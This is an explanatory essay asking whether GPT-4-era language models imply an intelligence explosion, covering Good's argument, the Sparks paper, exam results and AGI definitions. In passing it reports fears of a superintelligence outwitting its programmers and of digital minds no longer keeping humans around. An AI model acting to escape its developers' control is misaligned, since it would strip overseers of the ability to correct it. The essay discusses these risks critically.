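# Does an intelligence explosion follow from language models that approach human reasoning?

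## The argument from GPT-4 to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of improving AI, and years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959, when nobody knew how to build such a system. It returned to wide discussion in 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, a program that produces text and that did well on exams meant for people. Several scientists took it as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. AGI means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Some went on to argue that AGI would improve itself at a runaway pace, and that people would then lose control of events or no longer be needed.

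### How GPT-4 and its successors produce text

GPT-4 is a transformer, a neural-network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A neural network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then revises those lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. For example, the next word after "The nurse who trained the pilots" should be "was" rather than "were" because the subject is "nurse", four words before "pilots". Attention carries the information that "nurse" is singular forward to the position where the model predicts the next word.

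The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training improves these probabilities. Developers run the network over a huge body of text, and at each position the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The result is a language model. To write, it draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some further training on people's ratings of its answers, but everything it could do in 2023 depended on this loop.

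A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token, and many problems need more than that. In chain of thought, the model gets around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. To multiply 17 × 24, it first writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and then 408. Each step becomes part of the text, so the model can use it when producing later tokens. Users could already get GPT-4 to do this by asking. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and many later models were trained heavily to do it through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to success.

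Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes how developers usually train what are now called reasoning models. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. When an attempt ends in the right answer, training makes similar text more likely in future. The model learns to write longer chains of reasoning and gets more of them right. Salvaggio credits this method with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025, but he cautions that progress on checkable tasks does not show progress on the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. The people who drew conclusions from GPT-4 in 2023 had not seen these gains or this limit.

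### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Long before language models existed, Good (1959), who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought that whether this led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the matter.

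The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. His inference runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
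2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

From this, Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition. The one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, stops just before it. Without the condition, Good seems to promise an end to human effort, but he made that promise conditional on keeping the machine under control, a problem he did not solve.

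The third line almost certainly follows from the first two. The step from the third to the fourth is weaker, since "could design even better machines" leaves open how much better they would be and how long each would take. Good also began with a machine that *far surpasses* every person, while the arguments of 2023 begin with AGI, which only has to match people. A machine that matches a good engineer can design what that engineer can design. An argument from AGI to an explosion therefore has to include a reason why matching people is enough, for instance that the machine runs faster or in thousands of copies.

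Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's most capable systems fairly well. He believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. GPT-4 doesn't refute this, because it is not ultraintelligent, but its makers got this far mainly by training it on text, without a theory of how people think.

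An intelligence explosion is different from superintelligence and from recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive domain. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name used the word in place of Good's "ultraintelligence". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. An intelligence explosion is a speed that this process may or may not reach. Suppose each generation of a system designs the next, but the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. That is recursive self-improvement, but it levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, after decades of ordinary research by people.

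El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that authors often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. They respond by including the capacity for self-improvement in the definition of ultraintelligence. Good instead argued that an ultraintelligent machine would have this capacity, and his argument can be tested.

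"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into three schools. One expects technological change to feed on itself and accelerate along smooth curves. Another, the "event horizon" school, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. Only the third means Good's explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) leave the mechanism out of their definition, which starts at human-level AI, from which events lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The arguments from GPT-4 also start at human-level AI.

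### Four steps, and who asserted them

Set out in order, the reasoning that grew up around GPT-4 goes:

1. Transformer-based systems are approaching human reasoning.
2. So AGI is near.
3. AGI would set off an intelligence explosion.
4. People would then be unnecessary.

This argument is a composite. It is often associated with Tam Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that spring to speak freely; and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. None of them made the whole argument in this form.

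Hunt was the most direct about reasoning. In *Here’s Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he noted that GPT-4 had beaten 90 percent of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had beaten 10 percent, and added that most such tests are tests of reasoning. Hinton was more guarded. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reported that he told the BBC GPT-4 could already do simple reasoning, but that its reasoning was "not as good" as a person's. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, granted that no such system could yet carry a formal argument reliably through many steps, and remarked that most people can't either.

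"Approaching human reasoning" can mean getting results as good as a person's, by whatever process (human-level reasoning), or working by processes similar to a person's (human-like reasoning). Aguirre claimed human-level reasoning for many tasks, but when asked whether the systems think or reason in the senses humans do, he answered "probably they do not". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) summarises an interview in which Hinton went further and called the technology "a completely different form of intelligence". Hinton said that the models had at most a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suspected that its learning algorithm might be better than ours. So neither man's argument depends on the claim that transformers reason as people do, which critics have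 spent a lot of effort attacking.

All three thought a major advance was close, though with varying confidence. Hunt expected AGI "soon" and cited a Microsoft team's paper on GPT-4, misquoting "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in its title as "sparks of advanced general intelligence". Hinton had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this, according to the Daily Times's account of his New York Times interview. Even so, he told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, the chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be".

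Aguirre based his forecast on the growth in computation. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the amount used in the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. More computation had reliably brought more ability. He therefore called it "near certain" that known techniques, with enough computation and perhaps better algorithms, would yield systems better than typical people across a wide variety of tasks. He thought it very likely that they would beat experts at some of those tasks, and quite likely that generally superhuman systems would follow soon after. He said this could take as little as a few years, but that nobody knows.

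Only Hunt and Aguirre extended the argument to self-improvement. Hunt wrote that when AGI arrives, AI will be able to improve itself without human intervention. He compared this to AlphaZero, a Google program that became the world's best chess player in nine hours by playing against itself. The comparison is weak because AlphaZero got better at chess under a learning procedure that people had designed and that it never altered. The rules of chess also determined whether it had won each game, whereas improving AI in general has no such clear measure of success.

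Aguirre's case is better, and it supplies the reason that Good's lacked. He argued that once a system works broadly at the level of human experts, it is "very likely a short step" to a highly superhuman one, because developers could run many fast copies in parallel and the copies could share what they learn far more efficiently than people do. He added that each generation of AI was already helping to build the next, with people doing most of the work, and he saw no reason for this feedback to stop at the expert level. He wrote that there were "no significant damping terms", meaning nothing that would slow the feedback much. His conclusion depends most on this premise, but he supported it in about one sentence, citing abundant resources, growing talent and almost no regulation.

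In the interviews that Hamilton and Taylor reported, Hinton also worried about copies, but about ones that pool their knowledge, as if 10,000 people each knew at once whatever any of them had learned. He did not predict an explosion. Pooling knowledge would make a system very knowledgeable, but it wouldn't by itself lead the system to design a better successor.

The accounts differ most on what would happen to people. Hunt feared losing control to a superintelligence that outwits its programmers, and he did not discuss whether human work would still be useful. Aguirre wrote that humanity would have replaced itself as the dominant species. He too meant a loss of control, and he listed mass unemployment as a separate risk. He thought legal limits on computation could prevent all of this. Hinton came nearest to saying that people would be unnecessary. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer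 Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, describing the worst case at a conference in May 2023, called it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Hinton said digital minds might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

Whether people are needed is a separate question from whether they are in control. The owner of a business may do none of its work and still give the orders, and conscripts do necessary work without giving any. In 1959 Good described people released from work whose fate still depended on the machines' aims. In the four-step argument, "unnecessary" has to mean that machines could do all the work people now do, including physical work. Superior intelligence alone does not establish that they could.

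### What "follows" can mean

A conclusion follows deductively when it cannot be false while the premises are true. GPT-4's abilities do not entail an intelligence explosion in this sense. They do not even entail that AGI is near, because language models could approach human reasoning for years and never reach it. Critics who point this out are right, but few people claim that an explosion follows deductively.

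More often "follows" means that the evidence raises the probability of the conclusion. Hinton reasoned this way when he told the New York Times, in a remark Hunt quoted, to take the difference between AI five years ago and AI now and "propagate it forwards". Evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose (all the numbers from here on are invented) that before GPT-4 someone gave AGI within ten years a 10 percent chance, and that a model as good as GPT-4 was 80 percent likely to appear by 2023 if AGI was that close and 40 percent likely if it wasn't. Then its appearance should raise that person's estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18 percent, which is nearly double but still leaves AGI within ten years improbable.

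Chaining several steps lowers the probability further. Suppose each of the four steps is 70 percent likely, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that transformers are approaching human reasoning is then 70 percent. Adding that AGI is near brings it to 49 percent, adding the explosion to 34, and adding that people become unnecessary to 24. So a reader may find each step more likely than not and still expect the whole argument to fail. The total depends heavily on the individual estimates, and at 90 percent a step it would be 66 percent. Each step also has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. An explosion may look far-fetched today but much less so in a world that has already built AGI, so anyone who estimates each step from today's standpoint and then multiplies will usually get too low a number.

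The 24 percent is the probability of only one of the routes by which people could become unnecessary. If there were a one-in-ten chance of their becoming unnecessary even when the chain breaks, the total would rise by about 8 points, to 32 percent.

AI systems could level off at roughly human ability, with no explosion, and still take over most paid work because they cost less than wages. But if machines master AI research early, an explosion could come before AGI, while most other work still needs people. A system could be superb at writing training code and running experiments but hopeless at nursing or managing a building site. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of explosion by the feedback loops that drive them. The first needs only better software, the second also needs better chip designs, and the third needs both of these and expanded chip production. Forethought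 expects AI to automate the software loop first, and a program can check the results of most of the skills that loop requires, especially coding.

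## What GPT-4 showed and what counts as general intelligence

In 2023, people who claimed that AGI was near relied heavily on one paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published eight days after GPT-4 came out. Most of its 155 pages are examples of GPT-4 doing things that few people had expected from a language model. Some critics doubted the examples, while others accepted them but denied that they had much to do with AGI. The second disagreement is partly about what the term "AGI" means.

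### The "Sparks" experiments

According to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), an interview with Bubeck, his team evaluated GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Down To Earth reported that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and that the team's version was more powerful than the one the public got. That version handled only text. The team did not know what data OpenAI had trained it on, so they assumed it might have seen any published test. They made up new tasks and judged the answers themselves, a method they admitted was subjective and informal.

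"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Researchers can test for all of these, but the definition doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

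In the best-known test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and its code produced a crude but recognisable one. Because GPT-4 might have memorised such code, they then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked it to add the horn back, and it put the horn on the head. Another task, which WinBuzzer (2023) highlighted, was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would stay up. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on them.

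In mathematics, GPT-4 proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with a rhyme on every line. It also used tools. A language model can't look anything up by itself, but when the team told GPT-4 that it could write a command to call a search engine or a calculator, it did so where needed and used the results in its answers.

The team tested GPT-4's theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, with an updated version of a classic test for children. Alice puts a photo in one shared folder, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. When asked where Alice would look for the photo, GPT-4 correctly named the first folder.

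The team also recorded failures. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 rather than 92. It got only 58 percent of such sums right even when all four numbers had a single digit, and none when they were between 99 and 199. When the team had it write out the intermediate steps (a chain of thought), it got about 90 percent right for numbers up to 200.

Writing out steps didn't help GPT-4 when the first step depended on the last. Bubeck and his colleagues asked it for a poem whose last line uses the words of the first in reverse order and still makes sense. A person would look for a sentence that works in both directions before writing anything. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line that made no sense in reverse. It also failed a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that can be solved in five moves. Bubeck and his colleagues attributed the failures to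 the way the model writes, one token after another with no chance to go back, and called the lack of planning a basic limit of the design. Later reasoning models have the same design, but they can draft and discard attempts in a long chain of thought before they answer.

The team's claims were fairly careful. The abstract, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023), describes GPT-4's performance on these tasks as "strikingly close to human-level" and says that it would be reasonable to see GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI. The team did not claim that GPT-4 fully met their own definition. It planned poorly, and it did not learn from experience, because conversations did not change its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the same limitation.

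### The objections to "Sparks"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded almost at once. In extracts in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, he called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator, or Siri, was also an early yet incomplete version of AGI. The question is a good one because almost anything is an incomplete version of something greater, so the paper's claim means little until someone says what is missing and how hard it would be to add. Marcus thought that reliability, truthfulness and complex planning were missing, as they always had been.

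Marcus (2023) also complained that "everything must be taken on faith". Outsiders could not check whether the training data contained something like the stacking puzzle, and they could not rerun the tests because OpenAI never released that version. The horn experiment partly addresses the concern about training data, since a model could not work out where to put a missing part from memorised code, but it is only one experiment. Readers also cannot tell how many attempts the team left out, and a paper made of striking examples is much better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it.

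One reader defended the paper in the comments under Marcus's post, writing that AGI had never meant being right all the time and that ordinary people make plenty of mistakes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that many people dismissed the claim as a marketing stunt. Microsoft did have a stake, but that is a reason to check the results, not to think them false. Most of the individual feats held up well enough once millions of people had access to GPT-4, but they could not establish that it counted as general intelligence.

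### The exam results

OpenAI's evidence was more systematic. The company ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on more than 30 exams designed for people and estimated the percentile of each score, meaning the share of human candidates who did worse.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | about 63rd | about 99th |
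| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

The gains are large but uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 at writing essays about literature, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems on the programming site LeetCode. It scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a math contest for students up to tenth grade, but between the 45th and 66th on the AMC 12, which is for older students. People do not usually rank higher on the contest for older students.

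An exam score is also weaker evidence of ability if the candidate has already seen the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for this by searching GPT-4's training data for exam questions. It found a minority of them, ran each exam again without those questions, and reported the lower score. The check looked for matching strings of characters, so it would miss a reworded question. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, raises contamination as an objection to the bar exam result, but wrongly says that OpenAI documented no check for that exam. Programming contests allow a cleaner test because their problems are dated. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, publicised one such check, in which GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before its training data ended and none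 out of ten from afterwards.

GPT-4's bar exam result became the most famous, but the reported percentile was probably too high. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examines where the figure came from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the figure seems to have come from a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and on that chart a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers.

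GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates. Martínez then estimated first-time candidates' scores from official averages, assuming a bell curve, and put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of that group. Among people who passed, it was a little below the middle. On the essays alone, which make up half the exam, it ranked at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th of those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the original team's grading of the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the team rejected his conclusion.

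The re-evaluation compares GPT-4 with a different group of test-takers, but the score is unchanged and still a pass. In 2020, most people would have been astonished that a program could pass the bar exam. Martínez's more serious objection is that the exam is a poor measure of a lawyer. It tests general principles rather than the law of any one state, mostly in a format no client will ever use, and a model trained on much of the internet is in effect taking an open-book exam. An exam is a good measure of a person because people who pass it can usually do a lot of other things too, and nobody knew whether that was true of GPT-4.

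### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI*, tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They reviewed nine existing definitions and decided that a useful one should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. So a system could be an AGI without thinking in a human-like way. It would not need a body either, but it would need to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help. A system then gets a rating for how well it performs on *most* cognitive tasks:

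- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled" limits the comparison group to people who can read and write English when the task is writing English, and to programmers when the task is programming. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, as "Emerging AGI". They rated them Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. Competent AGI, which they thought was closest to what most people mean by AGI, did not yet exist.

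There is a good case that the best models of 2026 are Competent. They outdo the median professional in a wide range of written work, and they do far better than that in mathematics and programming. But the rating depends on which tasks are included, and the paper doesn't list them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)*, by researchers at Google, is an attempt to supply a list by first setting out the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

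### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, using tests adapted from those meant for people. A system that scores 100 points counts as an AGI.

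| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Two-thirds of GPT-4's 27 points came from the first three rows, which cover the abilities best learned from a large body of text. It got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and lost 2 points on culture. In reading and writing, it lost points because it struggled with individual letters, long documents and proofreading. Its 4 points in mathematics were 2 for arithmetic and 1 each for algebra and probability. The remaining 9 points came from holding short texts in working memory (2),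 retrieving ideas fluently (4), and reading, writing and calculating fast (3). It got no points for avoiding invented facts.

Some of the zeros are debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-4 could not perceive images, but OpenAI's report shows it explaining a joke in a photograph. The zero is right for the text-only version that the public first used. They also gave GPT-4 a zero for theory of mind, which the "Sparks" team had counted among its successes. The two results could both be right, since a model can pass a few well-chosen test stories and fail a long series of them.

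The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new can be generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. If memory storage counted for 40 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 60, GPT-5 would drop from 57 to 38. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no memory storage would be functionally impaired by "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores.

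*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the ten-ability definition with fixing the abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset. It also faults the definition for not settling whether performing well when prompted is enough. That is a large gap, since a person with a job also has to notice what needs doing.

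### Learning efficiency and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the whole approach of adding up skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence (2019)* he argued that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that with enough practice or built-in knowledge a system can be skilled at almost anything without being intelligent. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

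generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has met before. Priors are what its designers built in, and experience is what it has practised on. The score is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems master the same new game and play it equally well. For both, the difficulty is 20 and the priors are 10, in invented units. The system that needed 10 units of practice scores 20 / 20, or 1, while the one that needed 990 scores 20 / 1,000, or 0.02.

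GPT-4 looks poor when intelligence is measured by efficiency in acquiring skills, since it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to this efficiency, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. Efficiency in learning is also not much use until the learner has acquired some skills.

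Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, solved about 5 percent of them in 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had solved 97.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

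The foundation had meanwhile moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

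The scores differed because of the harness, the software that presents the game to a model, passes on its moves and controls which parts of earlier turns it can still see. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model can see. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. But customers use a model together with its software, and we don't consider people less capable because they take notes. The 99.9 percent is a real result for the AI system as a whole, though the engineers who built the harness deserve some of the credit.

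Neither number is Chollet's measure, because calculating that requires knowing how much practice on similar games went into GPT-6 Astra's training, and companies do not publish this. Keeping the test games secret stops a developer from training on those exact games but not from training on thousands like them. The foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. The puzzles also have limited weight in the ten-ability score. Hendrycks and colleagues count them under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was 3 points short of full marks, so solving every puzzle could raise its total from 57 to at most 60.

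### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is much higher than matching the median skilled adult, and Morris and colleagues place it at their Exceptional level. GPT-4 fell far short of it because it was not autonomous and could not be trusted to finish most jobs. The 2026 models are much closer in software and research, but people still direct and check much of that work, and it is unclear whether "most economically valuable work" includes manual work.

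AGI can also be defined by the money it makes. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining it as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Conversely, laws or customers' distrust could delay a capable system's use, and therefore its profits, for years. In *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?* (2023), George Siemens argued that a tool doesn't need general intelligence to replace or augment many jobs, as long as it fits into the way people already work.

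OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since backed away from a fixed threshold for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed to him "like a moment in time", and that people would probably not even agree on the year it arrived.

### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought AGI had already arrived. Their 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the key property of AGI is generality. Earlier AI systems did one thing each. GPT-4 and its rivals could discuss almost any topic in many languages, carry out tasks nobody had trained them for, and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They granted that the models had many flaws,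 but compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is still regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with performance. A system that attempts every kind of mathematics and is often wrong is general but unreliable. The ENIAC comparison doesn't fully answer this objection, because ENIAC usually calculated correctly when it was working.

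By 2026 that reply was much weaker, because models had become far more reliable. In a comment in Nature that year, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They say critics hold machines to standards they would never apply to a person. No human being is free of error or good at everything, and a brilliant physicist may speak only one language. People judge one another to be intelligent by what they say and do, and the four think the same evidence should count for machines. Part of their evidence is a 2025 study of Turing's imitation game, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

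The imitation game is the weakest part of the case because, as Morris and colleagues observed, it often measures how easy people are to fool. The point about double standards is stronger. It answers many objections that rest on single silly mistakes, but it is less effective against the objection from memory. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, as a defender could point out, but few would put that person in charge of a year-long research project, and an intelligence explosion depends on being able to run such projects.

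### Why the definition matters for an explosion

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that GPT-4 was an AGI, then the second step of the argument was true in 2023, and even an understatement. But the third step, that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion, is then doubtful, because GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 and no explosion followed. An AI at the Emerging level, slightly better than an unskilled person at most tasks, has no obvious way to start one, since unskilled people do not design neural networks.

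A stricter definition of AGI can rescue the third step. *How Far Are We From AGI (2024)* describes three levels of AGI. The first includes the systems of its day, and only the third can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". If AGI means the third level, the third step is true almost by definition. But under that definition, GPT-4's exam results and unicorn drawings do little to show that AGI is near, since the paper places such systems two levels below it.

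The argument looks sound only if "AGI" changes meaning partway through, as it does in Druzin and colleagues. They define AGI as a system that could learn any intellectual work and then improve "without any human input". They then cite the "Sparks" paper by Bubeck's team as a sign of how close AGI may be, and move from there to the intelligence explosion. But the definition in "Sparks" does not include self-improvement, and GPT-4 lacked one ability that the definition does include, learning from experience.

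Dividing AGI into grades makes this mistake easier to avoid. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) separates weak AGI, at the level of an average person, from partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level, and full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual work autonomously at or beyond that level. He classes OpenAI's o1 as weak AGI and thinks its successor o3, with suitable tools, may be partial AGI, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. His "short step" to superhuman systems starts from expert-level ability, so a system that is general but not expert does not support it.

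Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from the kind of AI that would drive an explosion, which they call "Recursive AI". It can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better systems. They also distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. They note that either type could arrive before or after AGI. An automated AI researcher might need a good long-term memory but could do without hearing, though each is worth 10 points on their scale.

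## Whether transformers reason as people do

An intelligence explosion requires systems that match the results of human reasoning, but they need not reason as people do. If a system designed a better successor, the successor would be no worse because its designer reasoned differently from people. Scheutz's argument in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?* (2025) likewise does not depend on how the models work internally. He observes that transformer-based models already outperform people in many specialised domains, though not in all, and he sees signs of a path towards machines that need no human help with their own development.

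The process still matters as evidence of what else a transformer can do. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly follow a simple recipe, because human abilities tend to occur together. If transformers reasoned as people do, one impressive result would be a good sign of many others, but otherwise each ability needs its own test. A process can also have limits that no amount of training removes, and mathematicians have proved some for transformers.

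### Following a series of swaps

Suppose five balls sit in a row in the order 1 2 3 4 5, and a list gives instructions for swapping them. Swapping the balls in places 1 and 3 gives 3 2 1 4 5. Swapping places 3 and 5 then gives 3 2 5 4 1, and swapping places 2 and 4 gives 3 4 5 2 1, so ball 5 ends up in the middle. A person would work through the list one swap at a time, keeping the current order in mind. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that the same structure occurs in following a chess game, running a computer program and tracking who has what in a long story.

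A transformer that has to answer at once cannot go through the list this way. It processes all the tokens together through the same number of layers, whether the list contains ten swaps or ten thousand.

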